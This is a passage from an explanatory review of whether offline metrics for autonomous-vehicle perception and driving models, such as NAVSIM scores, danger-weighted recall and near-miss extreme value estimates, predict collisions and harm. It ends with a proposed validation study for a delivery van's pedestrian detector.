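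The experiment used the right kind of outcome, but the offline scores came from recordings of the same drives that produced the collisions, so it did not test whether a score from one set of streets predicts collisions on another. It also used few detectors. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is 0.74 to 0.97 for plain average precision and 0.87 to 0.98 for the weighted version, so the advantage of weighting could be due to chance. Including half-trained detectors also made prediction easier, because any reasonable metric can be used to separate poor detectors from good ones, whereas a company usually has to choose between finished detectors with similar scores.

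Offline metrics are attractive because they are quick to compute. Scoring a detector offline took about four minutes, while driving the 36 routes took three days on one graphics processor. But Kaul and colleagues note that a car in a closed loop can replan and recover from an error, which an offline test cannot show. Some errors therefore fade, while others, like the small steering errors, add up.

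In 2026 *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* reported checking its geometric score against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. Collision rates are the right outcome to check against, but other researchers should repeat the check with their own detectors.

### Eight driving models on two benchmarks

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for complete driving models on two benchmarks. The offline scores come from NAVSIM, which evaluates a four-second plan against recorded traffic that does not react to the car. The closed-loop scores come from Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in CARLA with traffic that does react. Eight models had results on both.

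NAVSIM's main score is the product of a score for avoiding at-fault collisions, a score for staying on the road, and a weighted average of scores for time to collision, comfort and progress. The correlations below are rank correlations.

| Offline measure | Rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|
| Whole NAVSIM score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 |
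| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

The whole score predicted closed-loop driving performance well, and much better than the older measure, which is the distance from the path a human driver took. For the older measure, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven models. A negative value means that models with smaller errors tended to drive better. The correlation calculated from their table is −0.14. With only seven models, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

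Two features of the data could explain why the collision part predicted least, which makes the result less alarming. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so there was little difference to rank them by. SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but came only fifth in closed-loop driving, also has a large influence. Removing it raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.67. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's lower driving rank to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because they also say that the scoring rules behind these eight results keep speed penalties out of the driving score, although SafeDrive may still have run out of time on some routes.

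The driving score is a poor measure of harm. It multiplies the share of the route completed by 0.50 when the car hits a pedestrian, so a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes its route scores the same as one that stops safely halfway. A metric could therefore predict the driving score perfectly and still predict injuries poorly.

Wang and colleagues also found that the product of three of the five parts predicts the ranking as well as the full score does. They used the same eight models, so the shorter formula still needs to be tested on new ones.

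### From overlooked hazards to accidents

Another approach is to calculate accidents from component failures. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modeled a car that moves at random among eight states. The states are defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, fast or slow, and braking for a hazard or not. They took the rates of moving between states from recordings of human drivers.

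Each time the car enters a braking state, its perception system may briefly miss the hazard, and the late detection may cause an accident. In the model, an accident counts as serious if the car was travelling faster than 15 metres per second. In the first set of experiments, the rest of the car worked perfectly. The accident probabilities below are for 9,100 hours of driving.

| Chance of overlooking a hazard | Serious accident | Minor accident |
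|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About a tenth of this | About a tenth of this |

The researchers then allowed failures in only one braking state at a time. Failures during fast driving between intersections caused more of the serious accidents than failures at fast intersections did. At low speed, failures at intersections caused more of the minor accidents than failures between them. Systems with the same miss rate can therefore have different accident rates, depending on where the misses happen. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers first improve perception on fast, open stretches.

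They also varied the failure rate of the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond to a detected hazard. With perfect perception and the higher of the two policy failure rates they tried, the probability of a serious accident reached 0.012. By their figures, serious accidents were 12 times as likely as in the worst perception case and minor ones about 17 times as likely, though the paper describes the results as two orders of magnitude worse. The comparison depends on the failure rates they picked, so it doesn't prove that perception matters less.

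When both parts could fail and one hazard in 10,000 was overlooked, the probability of a serious accident was 0.018, or one in about 30 million kilometres at 60 km/h. Popov and colleagues consider their results poor compared with those of human drivers, who they say drive hundreds of millions of kilometres per death and several million per injury. Whether the car does worse depends on how many "serious" accidents are fatal, which the model does not specify.

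The model cannot validate a perception metric because it assumes the link between perception failures and accidents that validation would have to test. It gives each late detection a fixed probability of ending in an accident, so a tenfold drop in failures produces a tenfold drop in accidents. Popov and colleagues say this probability may be impossible to measure accurately, so they try a range of values. That makes the model useful early in a design, when engineers need to know which failure rates matter most and need careful measurement.

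### Shadow mode and safety indicators

Simulated streets may differ from real ones, so developers also test components in real traffic. In shadow mode, a new detector processes live images in a vehicle, but its outputs go only to a log while a person or an older system drives. Herd and colleagues call these outputs "safe probes" because a wrong one cannot hurt anybody.

Shadow mode can supply large samples from the actual operational profile, and for some tasks the labels can be collected automatically. The National Academies note that the true paths of cars and pedestrians become available within a few seconds of a prediction, so a program can check many predictions automatically. But if every sensor on the vehicle missed a pedestrian, the log has no path for the program to compare with.

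A shadow test is still an offline test because the new detector doesn't control the van. If the human driver slows down at dusk, the detector gets more time to find a man in a dark coat than it would if it were driving. The log also can't show whether the van would have hit him with the detector in control. Operators can therefore use shadow data to estimate how often a detector errs, but to validate a severity metric they also need to link the errors to outcomes. For example, they could check whether vans driven by the same detector have the most near-misses in the situations that scored worst in shadow mode.

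The UL 4600 standard calls for a continuing check of this kind. The developer of an autonomous vehicle writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and attaches safety performance indicators to claims in that argument. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and if the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false.

For the van, one indicator might be how often the detector loses track of a person in the van's path for more than half a second, with a limit of one in 10,000 encounters. A second might be how often the van makes an emergency stop for a pedestrian, with a limit of one in 5,000 encounters. If lost tracks stay within their limit but emergency stops happen twice as often as the second limit allows, either the limit on lost tracks is too loose or something else is causing the stops. Comparing indicators like these can show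 that a component metric has stopped predicting safety.

Troubitsyna and colleagues distinguish leading metrics from lagging ones. A leading metric, such as the number of lost tracks, measures warning signs before anybody is hurt, while a lagging metric measures the harm afterwards. A leading metric is useful only if it predicts a lagging one, and there is little published work on whether this is true for learned components. The National Academies found little research, standards or established practice on evaluating such components in operation.

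### Can near-misses stand in for crashes?

Near-misses are much more common than crashes, so they can give an answer sooner. Statisticians use extreme value theory to estimate the frequency of crashes from them. Suppose the van's operator records the shortest time to collision in every encounter and counts anything below 1.5 seconds as a near-miss. The excess is the amount by which the time falls below 1.5 seconds, so a crash has an excess of 1.5. For a near-miss, the theory gives

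P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

In an invented example, 100,000 encounters produce 400 near-misses with an average excess of 0.15 seconds. Three curves with this same average give very different answers:

| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Chance that a near-miss is a crash | Crashes per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
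| −0.1 | 0.165 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | Practically none |
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.000045 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.00057 | 2.3 |

With 400 near-misses, the 95% interval for ξ extends about 0.1 to either side of the estimate. If the estimate is zero, the data are consistent with all three rows, and the forecast ranges from practically no crashes to more than two per million encounters.

Estimating crash frequency from near-misses assumes that encounters are independent, that conditions stay the same and that crashes are more extreme versions of near-misses. The last assumption is the hardest to defend for a learned component. When a van brakes slightly late for pedestrians, the near-misses range smoothly from mild to severe. But if its detector never finds a pedestrian, the van doesn't brake, and the near-misses from late braking are little help in estimating how often that happens.

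Testing a metric against near-misses can also make it look better than it is. Many severity metrics use time to collision, so they will tend to agree with near-misses defined by time to collision, whether or not either predicts injuries. If the van's own detector identifies the near-misses, the count will omit those involving pedestrians it overlooks. An independent sensor or human reviewers should therefore record near-misses, and the definition of a near-miss should include something the metric does not use, such as a pedestrian jumping back.

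### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Crashes on public roads are the most direct evidence of safety. Popov and colleagues cite an early comparison by Waymo, covering a little over 7 million miles, in which its vehicles had fewer minor crashes of various types than human drivers. The difference was statistically significant in some of the places where Waymo operated. The mileage was too low for a conclusion about deaths, because at the average American rate human drivers would cause only about 0.08 fatal events in that distance.

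A low crash rate is evidence about the whole vehicle, including its maps, lidar, speed limits, monitors and remote assistants. It cannot validate the pedestrian detector's recall, because the fleet might be safe despite a mediocre detector. Validation also requires variation, because a fleet with one detector provides only one score and one crash rate, which is too little data to calculate a correlation.

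Data from several fleets or software versions would provide more pairs. But the fleets would also differ in routes and safeguards, and companies would have to publish component scores alongside their crash data. Troubitsyna and colleagues observe that the industry tends to treat training data as a competitive advantage, which makes models harder for outsiders to evaluate.

### Why is the evidence so thin?

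Harm is rare even in simulation. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested several perception systems by driving 155 simulated routes three times with each. A collision counted as preventable only if the need to brake arose early enough for the car to respond, and side and rear impacts were excluded. The systems compared had between 2 and 8 preventable collisions each in 465 runs. If the best and worst were equally safe, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The paper therefore claims to measure braking behaviour, not driving safety.

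A fleet on real roads that has 30,000 encounters a month and crashes once per million encounters would take almost three years to record a single crash. Monthly updates would have replaced the detector more than 30 times by then.

A detector that makes fewer dangerous errors can still lead to more accidents if safeguards stop a smaller share of them. Suppose detector E makes 100 dangerous errors and a monitor stops 95, while detector F makes 50 but the monitor stops only 30 because it shares F's blind spots. If each remaining error causes an accident, the van with E has 5 accidents and the van with F has 20. A metric that counts dangerous errors would correctly rate F as the better detector, but a buyer who relied on it would choose the more dangerous van.

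Simulators add errors of their own. Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated scenes with stretches of real video and compared three networks' average steering errors on each pair. For two networks, the errors differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs, but for the third, they did so in only 66%. They conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones. However, 2.5 degrees is also the error at which they fail a network, so a difference they accept could turn a pass into a failure.

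Finally, a metric can stop being informative once developers compete on it. Wang and colleagues cite a small network that matched the best offline scores on nuScenes with only the car's own speed and acceleration as input, presumably because a car's recent motion predicts its next few seconds well. They also cite work by Waymo researchers in which offline error predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models as data and computing power grew. The relationship did not hold between families, so a metric that predicts failures for one design may not predict them for another.

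### A study that could settle the question

No published study reviewed above meets all the conditions for validation, but a team with a good simulator could run one. Here is a design for testing danger-weighted recall on the delivery van:

1. **Fix the metric.** The team publishes the formula, every limit and weight in it, and the program that calculates it.
2. **Choose the detectors.** The team collects 60 finished detectors from at least a dozen designs, leaving out any that the metric's designers used. It sorts them into 30 pairs with almost the same plain recall.
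3. **Make the predictions.** The team scores all the detectors on recorded drives and deposits with an outsider a list of which detector in each pair should be safer.
4. **Drive.** Each detector controls the van in 10,000 simulated encounters, on streets and in weather that the recordings did not include. The team repeats this with three planners, and with the safeguards switched on and off.
5. **Measure the harm.** The simulator records preventable collisions and their impact speeds. The team converts the speeds into probabilities of death or serious injury and adds them up for each detector.
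6. **Compare.** The outsider counts the pairs in which the metric picked the less harmful detector.

If a detector leads to a collision in 1% of encounters, 10,000 encounters produce about 100 collisions, which is enough to estimate its collision rate to within about 20%. When two detectors are about equally safe, the metric's ranking will therefore sometimes disagree with their measured collision rates by chance.

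Pairing detectors with nearly the same recall tests whether the metric improves on recall alone. Choosing by recall would be little better than tossing a coin, so any success beyond that comes from the metric's weights. Coin tosses would pick correctly in 20 or more of 30 pairs only about 5% of the time, while a metric that is right 80% of the time would do so about 97% of the time. The team should therefore announce in advance that it will count any result below 20 against the metric. A result near 15 would suggest that the weights add nothing.

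The repeated runs could narrow the claim. If the metric reaches 20 with only one of the three planners, a developer should use it only with that planner. If it succeeds only with the safeguards off, it predicts the detector's dangerous errors but not the van's safety.

Success in the simulator would justify a trial on the road. Before each software release, the fleet's operator would use the metric to predict whether near-misses per 1,000 encounters will rise or fall on the same routes in similar weather. Reviewers who do not know the prediction would then count the near-misses. Once developers begin training detectors to score well on the metric, the team would have to repeat the whole study with those detectors, because the first study tested only detectors built before anyone had a reason to optimize for the metric.
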